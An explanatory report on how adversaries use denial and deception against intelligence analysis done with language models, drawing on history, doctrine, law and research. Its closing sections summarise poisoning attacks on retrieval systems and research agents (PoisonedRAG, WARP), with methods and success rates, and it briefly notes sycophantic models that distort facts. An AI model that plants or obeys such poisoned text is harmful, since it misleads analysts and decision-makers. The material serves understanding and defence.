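# Enemy denial and deception against intelligence analysis done with language models

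## What denial and deception are, and what language models do in intelligence analysis

Denial means keeping true information from an opponent's intelligence collectors through secrecy, concealment or silence. Deception means deliberately making an opponent believe something false so that they act to their own disadvantage. Until recently, people always read the incoming reports directly, but armed forces and intelligence services now use language models to process reports first. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and can therefore translate, summarise, answer questions and draft text. Some of the text that these services give a model comes from enemies who want the service to make a particular mistake, and who withhold some of the information that would correct it.

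Denial and deception usually go together. Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, define them separately but treat them as one practice, because a cover story is unlikely to work if the target can also see the truth. Bruce, who worked on the subject at the CIA in the 1980s and 1990s, describes denial in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (2020) as impeding collection to deprive analysis of information. His definition of deception covers false and misleading information, as well as information that is "true but tailored", which means accurate facts selected to lead the target to a wrong judgment.

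In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study that the CIA sponsored at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) write that a deceiver aims to condition what the target believes, to influence what the target does, and to benefit from what the target does. They complain that people often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first aim. They also distinguish deceiving from lying, since someone who tells a false story that nobody believes has lied but has not deceived anyone. By the same standard, when an office uses a language model, a false statement in the model's summary is a fault in the summary, but the deception succeeds only if a commander then moves his troops, or leaves them where they are, to his disadvantage.

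Daniel and Herbig's best-known distinction is based on how a deception changes the target's uncertainty. Some deceptions increase ambiguity by presenting several threats, each too plausible and serious to ignore, so the target waits for more information or spreads his forces thinly. Before the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943, British planners suggested they would land elsewhere in the Mediterranean and then pretended to postpone those landings twice, which left German officers unsure of both place and time. The US Army, in a manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2019), hopes this method will delay decisions, cause paralysis, and send enemy forces far from the real operation.

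Other deceptions mislead, reducing ambiguity by making one wrong answer attractive. Germany did this to Stalin in 1941 by passing off the build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain and encouraging his belief that an ultimatum would come before any attack. Barton Whaley, a historian of deception, concluded that the ruse left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

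In an invented example, an analyst considers four landing sites and gives probabilities of 40% to Calais, 40% to Normandy and 10% to each of two others. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which here is about 1.7 bits. A deception that increases ambiguity might move all four sites to 25%, which raises H to 2 bits. A misleading deception might move Calais to 85% and the others to 5% each, which lowers H to about 0.8 bits. Both deceptions reduce the probability given to Normandy, the true site, but the misleading one also makes the analyst more confident. An analyst or a model that reports uncertainty honestly therefore gives some warning of deception that increases ambiguity, but no warning of deception that misleads.

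In practice, deception that confuses and deception that misleads overlap. Daniel and Herbig place outcomes on a continuum from complete confusion to complete misdirection, and observe that a plan to mislead tends to shift towards confusion when the target delays the choice the deceiver wants.

Whaley classified deception differently, by what the deceiver does with the real and the false. He held that every deception both hides something real (dissimulation) and shows something false (simulation). The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) describes his scheme. A deceiver can hide a real thing by masking it so it goes unnoticed, repackaging it as something else, or dazzling the observer with confusing detail. He can show a false thing by mimicking something real, inventing something new, or decoying attention elsewhere. Whaley combined the three methods of hiding with the three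 of showing to get nine categories, and fitted every trick in a long list of conjuring tricks into one of them. The Council noted that nobody had yet checked whether independent judges would sort the tricks as he did. The scheme is still a useful checklist because it prompts analysts to ask what a piece of false evidence might be hiding. Bruce gives an example of repackaging. From the late 1940s, the Soviet Union built deep underground command posts outside Moscow and made the surface buildings look like research facilities to American overhead cameras.

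### Fortitude South, 1944

Operation Fortitude South, part of the Allied plan Bodyguard, combined nearly all of these elements. In the spring of 1944 the Allies were preparing to land in Normandy, and they wanted the German command to expect the main attack at the Pas de Calais, farther up the coast, where the Channel is narrowest.

A deception story is the false account of events that a deceiver wants the target to piece together. In this case, the story was that a very large force, the First United States Army Group under General George Patton, stood in south-east England opposite Calais. Any landing in Normandy would be a preliminary, after which Patton would cross the Channel. The army group began as a real skeleton headquarters for planning the invasion. Once the actual command went elsewhere, the deceivers kept the name and gave it imaginary divisions.

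The Allies spread the story through many channels, which are the routes by which information reaches the target. Radio operators imitated the traffic of formations that had no soldiers. Dummy landing craft lay in harbours for German reconnaissance aircraft to photograph. Allied bombers struck around Calais as they would have before a landing there. Newspapers carried items that supported the story, and double agents, whom the Germans took for their own spies, sent reports from Britain. Most of this information reached German analysts in fragments that they had to assemble themselves. The exception was Juan Pujol, the double agent the British called Garbo, who told his German controllers outright three days after the landing that Normandy was a diversion.

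The Allies also had to practise denial, hiding the readiness and destination of the real force in the south of England while they drew attention to the false one in the south-east.

The Allied planners wanted the German divisions near Calais to stay there while the beachhead in Normandy was weak. They used intercepted messages to learn whether the Germans believed the story. British codebreakers deciphered German military signals, and American codebreakers read the telegrams of Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin. After a talk with Hitler in late May 1944, Oshima reported that Hitler expected a landing in Normandy or Brittany and then a larger one across the Strait of Dover. The planners also learned from the questions that German controllers asked the double agents. They could then strengthen the parts of the story that the Germans doubted and leave alone the parts that they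 had accepted.

Strong German forces stayed around Calais for six weeks after the landing. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the deception, because Hitler and many of his generals already thought Calais the more likely landing site, and Daniel and Herbig say historians can seldom determine exactly how much a deception influenced a decision. The misdirection was also incomplete. German troops still covered the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg, so Daniel and Herbig put Fortitude South, on the eve of the landing, about three-quarters of the way from confusion to full misdirection.

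### A report's path through a model-assisted office

Daniel and Herbig also describe the target's side, in terms that fit an intelligence office well. Monitors watch the channels, analysts evaluate and combine what comes in, and gatekeepers decide what goes up to the leaders, whose decisions the deceiver is trying to influence. Five things can happen to a planted clue, which they call a signal. It may never arrive, it may be damaged in the channel, or it may arrive intact and the analyst may read it as the deceiver hoped, misread it, or throw it out.

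In 1944, people did all of this work. Suppose instead that Foreign Armies West, the German army section that estimated Allied strength, had been organised like an office of 2026. Suppose also that it had received a message in Spanish from an agent in Britain who had seen American troops in Kent wearing an unfamiliar shoulder badge.

The first step is collection, in which the message enters a database together with radio intercepts, newspaper articles and descriptions of air photographs. Ideally each item carries its provenance, the recorded history of who produced it, how the service obtained it and what anyone has done to it since. If Allied deceivers wrote the message, it is a planted document, but nothing in the database marks it as one. A planted document is a text that an opponent writes or alters so that the target's analysts or systems will find and believe it.

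A model then translates it. Modern systems do this quickly and mostly well, but mistakes with small words can matter a lot. An agent may have seen the troops himself or heard about them from a barman, and if the translation drops "they say", it presents a rumour as an observation. An analyst who knows no Spanish will not notice. Translation is one place where Daniel and Herbig's damaged signal occurs, and the damage can help or hurt a deceiver.

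The next task is triage, the sorting of incoming material by relevance and urgency. A service may collect far more in a day than its staff can read in a year, so a model labels and scores each item and passes some of them to people. Gatekeeping therefore now happens at the start of the process as well as at the end. Items with low scores stay in the archive, where a later search may or may not find them. A deceiver wants his clues to get through triage and the genuine reports about Normandy to be left in the archive.

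Some days later an analyst types a question: where is Patton's army group, and what is it preparing to do? A language model by itself has only what it absorbed in training, which cannot include last week's intercepts. Offices therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. In the common version, a program has already cut the archive into passages and turned each into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to the question and scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

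score(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the vector of the question and d is the vector of a passage. The software puts the passages with the highest scores, perhaps ten or twenty, in the model's input together with the question. The model then writes an answer, usually with references to the passages.

The formula measures how closely a document's subject matches the query's. It does not account for whether the document is true or its source reliable, unless the designers add a term for that. A false report about Patton's army group therefore scores high on a query about that army group, while the archive probably contains no document saying that the divisions do not exist. Some offices add a second model to reorder the results, or filters for date and source. These can help, but they are limited to what the archive contains.

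A larger question may go to a deep research agent, a system in which a language model plans a search, reads many sources over several steps and writes a report. Asked where the Allies will land, such an agent might search for troop locations, find Patton's name, search for Patton, find Dover, and then look for landing craft near Dover. Plain RAG usually selects from the archive once, while the agent bases later searches on what it has already read, as a good investigator would. An item that comes up early can therefore influence what else the agent looks for.

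The model then summarises and drafts. It might reduce fifty reports to two pages, then reduce those pages to key judgments, the short statements at the head of an intelligence assessment that may be all a busy reader reads. Each reduction drops detail, and the details most likely to go are those that seem administrative, such as a source's access, a gap in reporting, or a date that does not quite fit. These details are often what would let a careful reader doubt a deception story.

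A human analyst reviews the draft before it goes to a decision-maker. Written standards require American analysts, among other things, to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty and separate evidence from judgment. A draft on Patton's army group could meet all of these requirements and still be wrong, since the sources existed, the quotations were accurate and the conclusion followed from the evidence. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to go back to the Spanish message and ask how its author came to be in Kent.

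The main change since 1944 is in who reads the raw material. A German officer might have handled the agent's message himself and remembered that the same agent had been wrong before. In an office that uses language models, most items may be processed only by software, and the analyst sees each one as a line in a summary. Whether this makes deception easier is an open question, because software that processes everything might also detect a contradiction that a tired officer would miss.

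### What is in use in 2026

Few offices are known to use models for the whole sequence, but intelligence services have confirmed using them for many of the steps. Ewbank (2024), a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, listed triage, translation and transcription among the agency's uses of AI, and called a platform named OSIRIS the most vivid example.

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the fullest recent public account in Washington on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. They would also sort material and flag trends for analysts to review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a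 decade. He also said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One went no further than that, but The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays reporting by Politico, called the report fully autonomous, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as "written without human involvement". Defense One's wording is safer, because someone must at least have chosen the task and given the system its material, and an officer may have checked the text before anyone relied on it. Defense One gave neither the report's subject nor its sources, so its account provides no basis for judging how well the report would resist deception.

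Most of what Ellis described is still a plan, but the agency's leaders want to carry it out quickly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes the director, John Ratcliffe, on waiting for a risk-free approach to new technology: "It doesn't exist. We have to move fast."

The US armed forces have two large systems of their own, Maven Smart System and GenAI.mil. Maven, built by Palantir, grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. It combines sensor data and reports on a common map for targeting and planning, and now includes language models. NATO bought a version in 2025. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, is much more general. It gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models, at first Google's Gemini, for unclassified work. There may be few steps between an error in Maven and a decision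 to use force, while GenAI.mil gives summarising and drafting tools to a great many people who have no training in spotting deception.

Intelligence agencies may have to replace their models at short notice. Defense One reports that in early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the products of Anthropic, an AI company, a supply chain risk after the company declined to ease restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic went to court. Ellis, without naming the company, said the CIA wanted several suppliers so that no single one could constrain it. Models differ in how they treat conflicting sources, so an office that has tested one against planted documents will have to test its replacement as well.

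### How intelligence reporting differs from ordinary text

Someone who asks a consumer chatbot about a drug's side effects is also at risk from false text. Advertisers, hoaxers and careless writers put a lot of it on the web. But they write for a general audience, and the user can check the answer against the drug's leaflet, a regulator's page and clinical trials.

The author of an intelligence report may be an opponent who has studied its reader. Godson and Wirtz list four things that help a deception campaign: a coherent plan, an understanding of how the target sees the world, channels to reach the target, and feedback on how the target has received the story. The last three depend on knowledge of the target, and Godson and Wirtz say that spies, press leaks and official disclosures have shown adversaries how American intelligence collects information and what its biases are. The National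 Research Council describes an especially strong form of such deception, which the writer Edward Epstein attributed to James Angleton, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA. An outside man poses as an informant and supplies false information. An inside man, a mole in the target's service, reports how the service received it, and the deceivers adjust what they supply next.

If an intelligence office uses a commercial language model, an opponent with access to the same model can learn something about how it processes text without needing a mole. The opponent would still not know the office's archive, its instructions to the model or its analysts' habits, so these remain worth protecting. Several armed forces have begun to write doctrine for deceiving an enemy's AI.

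The other difference is that the truth often cannot be looked up. Michael Hayden, who directed both the NSA and the CIA, said, "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." In *AI and expertise*, Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, writes that decision-makers delegate both observation and interpretation to intelligence because they cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or inspect its missiles themselves. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that generative AI works best with plenty of reliable data, whereas any question worth an intelligence analyst's time rests on incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory information.

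Denial systematically makes this worse. On an ordinary subject the true account is usually the most common one, so a reader who compares many sources has a fair chance of finding it. When an opponent hides the truth and promotes a falsehood, a larger share of the available text supports the falsehood, and a larger search may bring in more of it. In 1944 a German analyst could have collected hundreds of items about Patton's army group, but the Allies took care to hide any evidence that most of it was imaginary.

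The deceiver also has an advantage in timing. Nearly all deceptions are eventually discovered, as Daniel and Herbig remark, but the deceiver needs his to last only until he has benefited from it. The German command could be sure there would be no second landing only after none had come, and by then the Allies were firmly ashore. The purpose of the underground command posts near Moscow stayed hidden for decades, until US Air Force analysts exposed it in the early 1980s after comparing ten years of imagery. An office that wants to know how often planted documents mislead its model has the same trouble, because it can count only the deceptions it eventually discovers.

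## How armed forces plan to deceive an opponent's AI

Armed forces have published a good deal about how they would deceive an opponent's AI, but very little about doing it. Most of the public material is doctrine, articles by serving officers, exercises and sales literature. Recent successful deceptions, chiefly in Ukraine, misled commanders and their sensors, and outsiders cannot tell how much the commanders' AI contributed to their mistakes. The pro-Russian Portal Kombat network has put articles where commercial chatbots find them, but there is no publicly confirmed case of an armed force misleading an enemy's intelligence analysts through a language model.

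Much of the writing is also about recognition systems rather than language models. A recognition system labels objects in camera, radar or heat images, so an inflatable tank can fool it directly. A language model usually receives a report that a person or another system has seen a tank. A decoy can still reach the model indirectly, as a line in a description of an air photograph, but fooling a sensor with a decoy does not prove that a planted document would fool a language model.

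### Chinese writing on "counter-AI" warfare

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a scheme from PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, for attacking an enemy's AI through its data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data feed the enemy junk or corrupted examples, or change what its sensors pick up. A vehicle might carry coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar profile, heat and even engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weak spots to make it misclassify things or waste time on fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power range from missile and cyber strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that keep the enemy's computers busy. PLA Daily argued that attacking all three at once works most reliably.

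In an intelligence office that uses language models, a planted document is an attack on data. A document worded to exploit how the model processes text would also be an attack on the model's algorithm. Destroying the office's link to its archive would be closer to denial than to deception.

The PLA has practised parts of this. In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, a Blue Force fired on what it took for Red artillery. Many of the guns were decoys, and the Red commander had added what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified them as real. Blue's fire revealed the positions of its own guns, and exercise control then announced that Blue had lost more than half its fire units. This was deception in the full sense because it led Blue to act to its own disadvantage. But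 these were losses in an exercise, the explanation comes from the Red commander, and the false signatures might have fooled Blue's gunners without any AI.

Other Chinese work is defensive. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets so that its pilots would learn to tell them apart, and a 2024 study examined how underwater drones could ignore acoustic decoys. Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, devices that generate false radar targets, and software that tests how well language models resist attack. Chinascope, which summarises Chinese publications in English, reports that a January 2026 article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party newspaper, lists AI-generated decoys among its countermeasures and claims that "intelligent" electronic warfare is moving from theory to active deployment. This is the newspaper's own account of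 progress, and catalogues and drills are weak evidence of how these methods would work against a foreign army.

### American proposals

Two US Army officers, Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, argue in Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* that deception must now fool both the enemy commander and the AI that advises him. They start with the battle of Cannae in 216 BCE, where the Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's army. Hannibal put his weaker troops in the centre. The Romans took this for an opening and pushed into it until his stronger infantry and cavalry closed around them. The weakness was real, but the Romans misunderstood why it was there. Askew and Salinas want planners to mislead AI systems in a similar way, by feeding them "accurate if misleading data", because armies can no longer count on hiding their movements from sensors.

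Askew and Salinas also suggest breaking the enemy's trust in his AI. A commander could flood it with false signals, present it with things unlike its training data, or attack the sensors that supply it. This conflicts with their first proposal, because a planner who wants the enemy's AI to point to the wrong beach needs the enemy to keep trusting it. Breaking trust therefore suits a deception meant to increase ambiguity, but helps little when the aim is to make the enemy certain of something false. They don't discuss this choice. Their evidence is Cannae and Fortitude South, and they report no test on an AI system.

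American doctrine is divided on whether the machine is itself a target. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a study for the think tank New America, describes US joint doctrine as normally treating the enemy's collection system only as a means of getting information to the decision-maker. The Marine Corps, in a 2022 publication, refers more broadly to deceiving "the human mind, the machine the human relies on, or both". A planner who targets the machine may be satisfied too early, when the summary is wrong but the enemy commander has not yet acted on it.

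In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States covertly corrupt the data on which opponents train military AI, before any war begins. Such poisoning changes the model itself, whereas a planted document changes only the model's input. Conti argues that opponents who keep using a damaged system will still lose time to its errors and to their doubts about it. He concedes that corrupted data would make misidentification more likely but not certain. He also expects opponents to try the same against the United States, which relies heavily on open, commercial and foreign data. The article gives his personal view and is not evidence of an American programme.

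The army is also preparing more conventional equipment. According to Small Wars Journal, Major General Paul Stanton leads an effort to field electromagnetic decoys and other devices that "raise the noise floor" around American forces. Modern War Institute's *Deceive or Die* argues that junior commanders must use deception throughout a campaign instead of leaving it to senior staffs at the start.

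### Automated deception planners

Under most of these ideas, people would still plan the deception. In *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?* (2019), Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, suggested that software might do it instead. They imagined "fog of war machines", programs that would arrange decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment to confuse an opponent's sensors and analysts.

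Geist and Blumenthal based their idea on the generative adversarial network, then the usual way of making deepfakes. In such a network, one program, the generator, makes fakes, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real examples. Each learns from the other's results. They thought this method could produce convincing sensor signatures of military targets, as well as scenes that make no sense to people or machines, which would increase ambiguity.

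The side that hides probably has the advantage. An army has complete data on its own forces and can model exactly how they look to a sensor, while the opponent has to build his tracking software from data that are noisy, incomplete and perhaps false. The hiding side can also mix fake transmissions into its genuine radio traffic, so that the opponent never gets clean examples to train the software on. Software that combines reports from many sensors also has to use approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers and which a deceiver might learn to exploit.

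The weak point is the discriminator. A generator improves through thousands of rounds of feedback from the discriminator on which fakes failed. In war, the discriminator that matters is the enemy's own system, which the planner does not have. He can train against a substitute, but the resulting fakes may not fool the enemy's system. Geist and Blumenthal themselves quote the strategist Paul Bracken as saying that it is hard to prove that a deception will really work. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Corn writes that armed forces are rapidly developing and using generative AI to fake text, voices and sensor signatures. Fakes have become much easier to produce since 2019, but it has not become much easier to find out whether they worked.

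### What happened in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best recent evidence that deception can work under constant surveillance. Ryan and Singer, who made several field visits and interviewed military and political leaders in Ukraine and Israel, think the popular term "battlefield transparency" overstates what sensors can do. They argue that nobody could achieve surprise on a truly transparent battlefield, yet both sides in Ukraine have achieved it.

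Before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played recordings of Ukrainian voices. Ukraine then attacked elsewhere with ground robots and drones, and took the trench without sending any soldiers across the line. Earlier that year, Ukraine had gathered troops in the Sumy region, ostensibly to defend it, then used them to invade the Russian region of Kursk. Even if Russia saw the troops, it could have misjudged their purpose, especially as Ukraine had encouraged the belief that it could not mount a large offensive. Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overload Ukraine's air defences. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready* (Singer, 2025) gives another example, Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to blow up a dozen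 of Russia's most valuable aircraft.

These cases show that deception is still possible despite cheap sensors. They don't show how often it succeeds, because a deception that fails quietly is much less likely to be studied. Ryan and Singer expect surprise to become harder as sensors spread. They also don't say that Russian software, rather than Russian officers, misjudged the troops at Sumy.

### The deceiver's guesswork

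A planner who wants to deceive an office that uses language models first has to guess what the model reads. Recorded Future (2025), a company that studies cyber threats, found a patent application in which a Chinese state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on open sources, human sources, intercepts, imagery and technical intelligence. The application does not show that the model exists, but if the PLA built it, a false newspaper article might have to compete with intercepts and satellite images that the deceiver could not alter. According to one of the maxims that the CIA collected in 1981 and that Ryan and Singer reprint, a target is harder to deceive if he has more channels of information, but more likely to believe the deceiver who controls more of them.

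He must also guess how the system weighs its sources. One office may trust intercepts over the press, while another may have software that ranks newer items first. For a single planted document, the planner's chance of success is roughly

P(success) = P(collected) × P(retrieved) × P(endorsed) × P(accepted) × P(acted on)

where each probability assumes that the steps before it have succeeded. The office collects the document, the software retrieves it, the model endorses its claim, the analyst accepts the draft, and the commander does what the deceiver wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The product is about 8%. A document so well made that the model always endorsed it would raise this only to 14%. More documents might improve the odds of retrieval, but each gives a careful analyst another chance to find a mistake. And a real planner would know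 none of the five numbers.

In 1944 the Allied planners could correct their guesses by reading German and Japanese messages. The CIA's maxims also call for feedback, and NATO doctrine requires planners to check that their own collectors can confirm whether the enemy has believed the story. To see what a language model made of a planted document, a planner would need to get the enemy intelligence office's drafts through a spy or a break-in to its network. Otherwise the planner has to infer it from what the enemy does. This was easy at Zhurihe, where Blue's guns fired at the decoys. It is much harder when the aim is to keep enemy troops where they are, since they may stay because the enemy believed the story, never saw it, or is short of fuel.

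Testing a deception on a copy of the opponent's model can help a little. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Anything an opponent learned by experimenting on the commercial version of Claude would go out of date when the Americans changed supplier.

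### Are centralised commands easier to deceive?

Rigid, centralised commands may seem the easiest to deceive through AI. If every headquarters relies on one system, one false item can mislead them all, and officers afraid to contradict a superior may keep their doubts to themselves. A model whose output supports the superior's view would make this worse. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that PLA Daily has called models that alter facts to suit their users' biases a "severe threat".

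But the warning also shows that the PLA is aware of the problem. Defense One reports that PLA writers want deception included in simulations and war games so that officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice from a machine. Chinese commanders are also personally responsible for drawing up deception plans, whereas Western forces tend to leave this to specialists. An officer who has planned deceptions may be quicker to suspect one. The New America study concludes that a "deception gap" has very likely opened between authoritarian and democratic armed forces, with the democracies behind.

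American forces have their own shared picture. An intelligence official quoted in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* described one that draws on dozens, if not thousands, of data sources, updates every 15 minutes and now goes to operators as well as analysts. A false item in that picture could spread widely in a force that prides itself on delegating decisions.

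None of the sources cited here compares how often centralised and decentralised staffs fall for the same planted material, so the claim is a guess. Dependence on a single system that nobody checks is probably a greater weakness than centralisation, and either kind of command can have it. Centralisation should matter most when a junior officer has evidence against the shared picture but is afraid to report it. PLA Daily articles about how officers ought to behave don't show how often that happens.

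### Damage beyond the intended target

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that armies will increasingly attack the data behind an opponent's decision support systems, the software that helps commanders choose what to do. These systems work better with more data, so armed forces combine intelligence with commercial and public sources, and each added source gives an opponent another place to corrupt the data. That corruption may also harm people the opponent never meant to deceive. Bresnick and Probasco illustrate the risk of combining sources with a case in which a Chinese ship was nearly boarded after a mistaken AI-assisted report, though they do not attribute the mistake to an enemy.

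False data can also harm other people who use it. If a navy falsified commercial shipping records to hide a convoy, for example, it might also mislead insurers, ports and rescue services. Bresnick and Probasco list economic losses, civilian harm and escalation among the possible results. Escalation is perhaps the most worrying for the deceiver, since a misled opponent may wrongly expect an attack and strike first.

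Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu in August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He said his own staff had made deepfakes that outsiders probably could not have recognised. According to Defense One, he also said the government was working to protect its data sets from attacks he expected AI agents to make. Such agents might alter records that a service already holds, rather than plant new documents from outside. Bradley gave no example of an enemy having done this, so his remarks are a forecast, though he has good access to classified information. A former State Department intelligence official told the same outlet that the government had given up offices that watched for foreign influence, and that analysts elsewhere were now less likely to raise concerns about it.

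### Ruses and perfidy

Most of the deceptions in this section are lawful in war. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and false information. A false report that an armoured division is in Kent, for example, is a ruse. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection or obliges him to give it, with the intention of betraying that belief. Giving a convoy false medical identification so it can get close and attack is perfidy if the attack kills, injures or captures someone. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol and dispute how much harm the prohibition covers.

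The article on perfidy refers to an adversary's belief, and software arguably has no beliefs. In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026), the lawyers Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei argue that this should make no difference, because a system that holds fire after classifying a convoy as medical has relied on the false signal in the relevant sense. Otherwise, the armies whose systems most faithfully respect hospitals and ambulances would be the easiest to attack, and would have a reason to stop building them that way. This reading of the article's purpose is persuasive, but it is the lawyers' interpretation, not a court ruling.

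A lawful ruse can still get civilians killed, if the enemy bombs a village because he thinks there are tanks in it. Corn considers the deceiver clearly responsible if he takes control of the enemy's weapon and directs it at civilians. Corn finds it much harder to hold the deceiver responsible for only corrupting the enemy's judgment, partly because doing so might excuse the enemy from checking his target. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, would instead make responsibility depend on whether the deceiver could foresee the harm.

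The law of armed conflict applies only once a conflict has begun, but White points out in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that states are likely to corrupt an opponent's training data years earlier, in peacetime, when human rights law covers only part of the harm.

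## How planted material reaches the model

Planted text can influence a language model's answer in two ways. It can be retrieved and added to the model's input when an analyst asks a question, or it can be part of the training data and so alter the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model writes.

A document planted for retrieval can work within days of publication, and an analyst can often trace an answer back to it. With text planted in training data, there is no easy way to find out which texts a model learned a particular claim from, and deleting a document from the web does not change models already trained on it. But the deceiver has to publish the text months or years ahead and hope that a developer collects it, so planting training data is of little use for hiding a landing planned for next week.

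A document can also carry hidden instructions to the model, which is a separate attack called prompt injection.

### Why a relevant passage need not be true

A planted passage may have difficulty ranking among the ten with the highest cosine scores when many other passages cover the same subject. If the opponent has kept the subject secret, there may be very few competing passages, so denial also helps a planted document rank in the top ten.

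Developers usually train the program that produces the vectors on questions paired with passages that answer them. The program learns to place a question near text that looks like an answer, even if the answer is wrong. "Patton's army group is in Kent" and "Patton's army group is not in Kent" will both be close to "Where is Patton's army group?" Older software that counts shared words has the same weakness. Web search engines also use links between sites and other signs of popularity, but an opponent who owns many websites can fake some of these signs.

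A high rank may even be slight evidence against a passage. The deceiver writes his text to match the question, while the author of a genuine report usually had some other purpose. By Bayes' rule,

odds(genuine : planted, among selected) = odds(genuine : planted, in archive) × P(selected | genuine) / P(selected | planted)

In a hypothetical archive, 180 passages about the landing are genuine and 20, or 10%, are planted. The software selects 5% of the genuine passages, which is 9, and 30% of the planted ones, which is 6. Planted passages therefore make up 40% of the 15 that the model reads.

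*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed early on how little planted text an attacker needs. The experimenters added five texts for each question they targeted to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. On a standard set of search questions, the system then gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time, while five earlier methods each succeeded less than 70% of the time. Five planted texts can be all or half of what the model reads when the software passes on only five or ten passages. Rewording and filters for odd-sounding text did not provide enough protection. In a follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attacker planted only one text per question, and the attack still outperformed existing ones.

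In these experiments the attacker knew the question in advance and could add texts to the database, but a real deceiver may have neither advantage.

### Why research agents return to the same pages

An outsider may be able to plant material that a deep research agent will retrieve, even without predicting what the user will ask or what the agent will search for. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that different questions can lead an agent to the same page. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from platforms where users supply the content, most often Reddit. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved some of these pages for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video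 for 11 different questions comparing products.

An agent may word its searches in dozens of ways, but the same search engine tends to return the same popular discussions for searches on the same subject. An attacker can find these pages by running similar searches, then add a comment to one of them instead of having to get a new page into the results. Zhang and colleagues call this attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey of 34 studies, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider the use of pages that already rank well to be its main insight.

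Zhang and colleagues tested WARP without changing anything on the web. They put software between each agent and the search engine. When a real search returned the chosen page, the software added about 13 words to the short extract that the agent received, recommending an invented restaurant, product or service. If the search did not return the page, the software did nothing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the reports. With one altered page per topic, the results were:

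| System | Runs in which the search returned the altered page | Reports naming the invented item, when it did | Reports naming the invented item, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this figure. In the detailed results, however, that range is the share of reports that named the invented item when the search had returned the page (third column of the table). Over all runs, the share was 22–37%.

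Longer pages gave only limited protection. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, on up to three pages per topic. The planted words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, yet 18–31% of all reports named the invented item.

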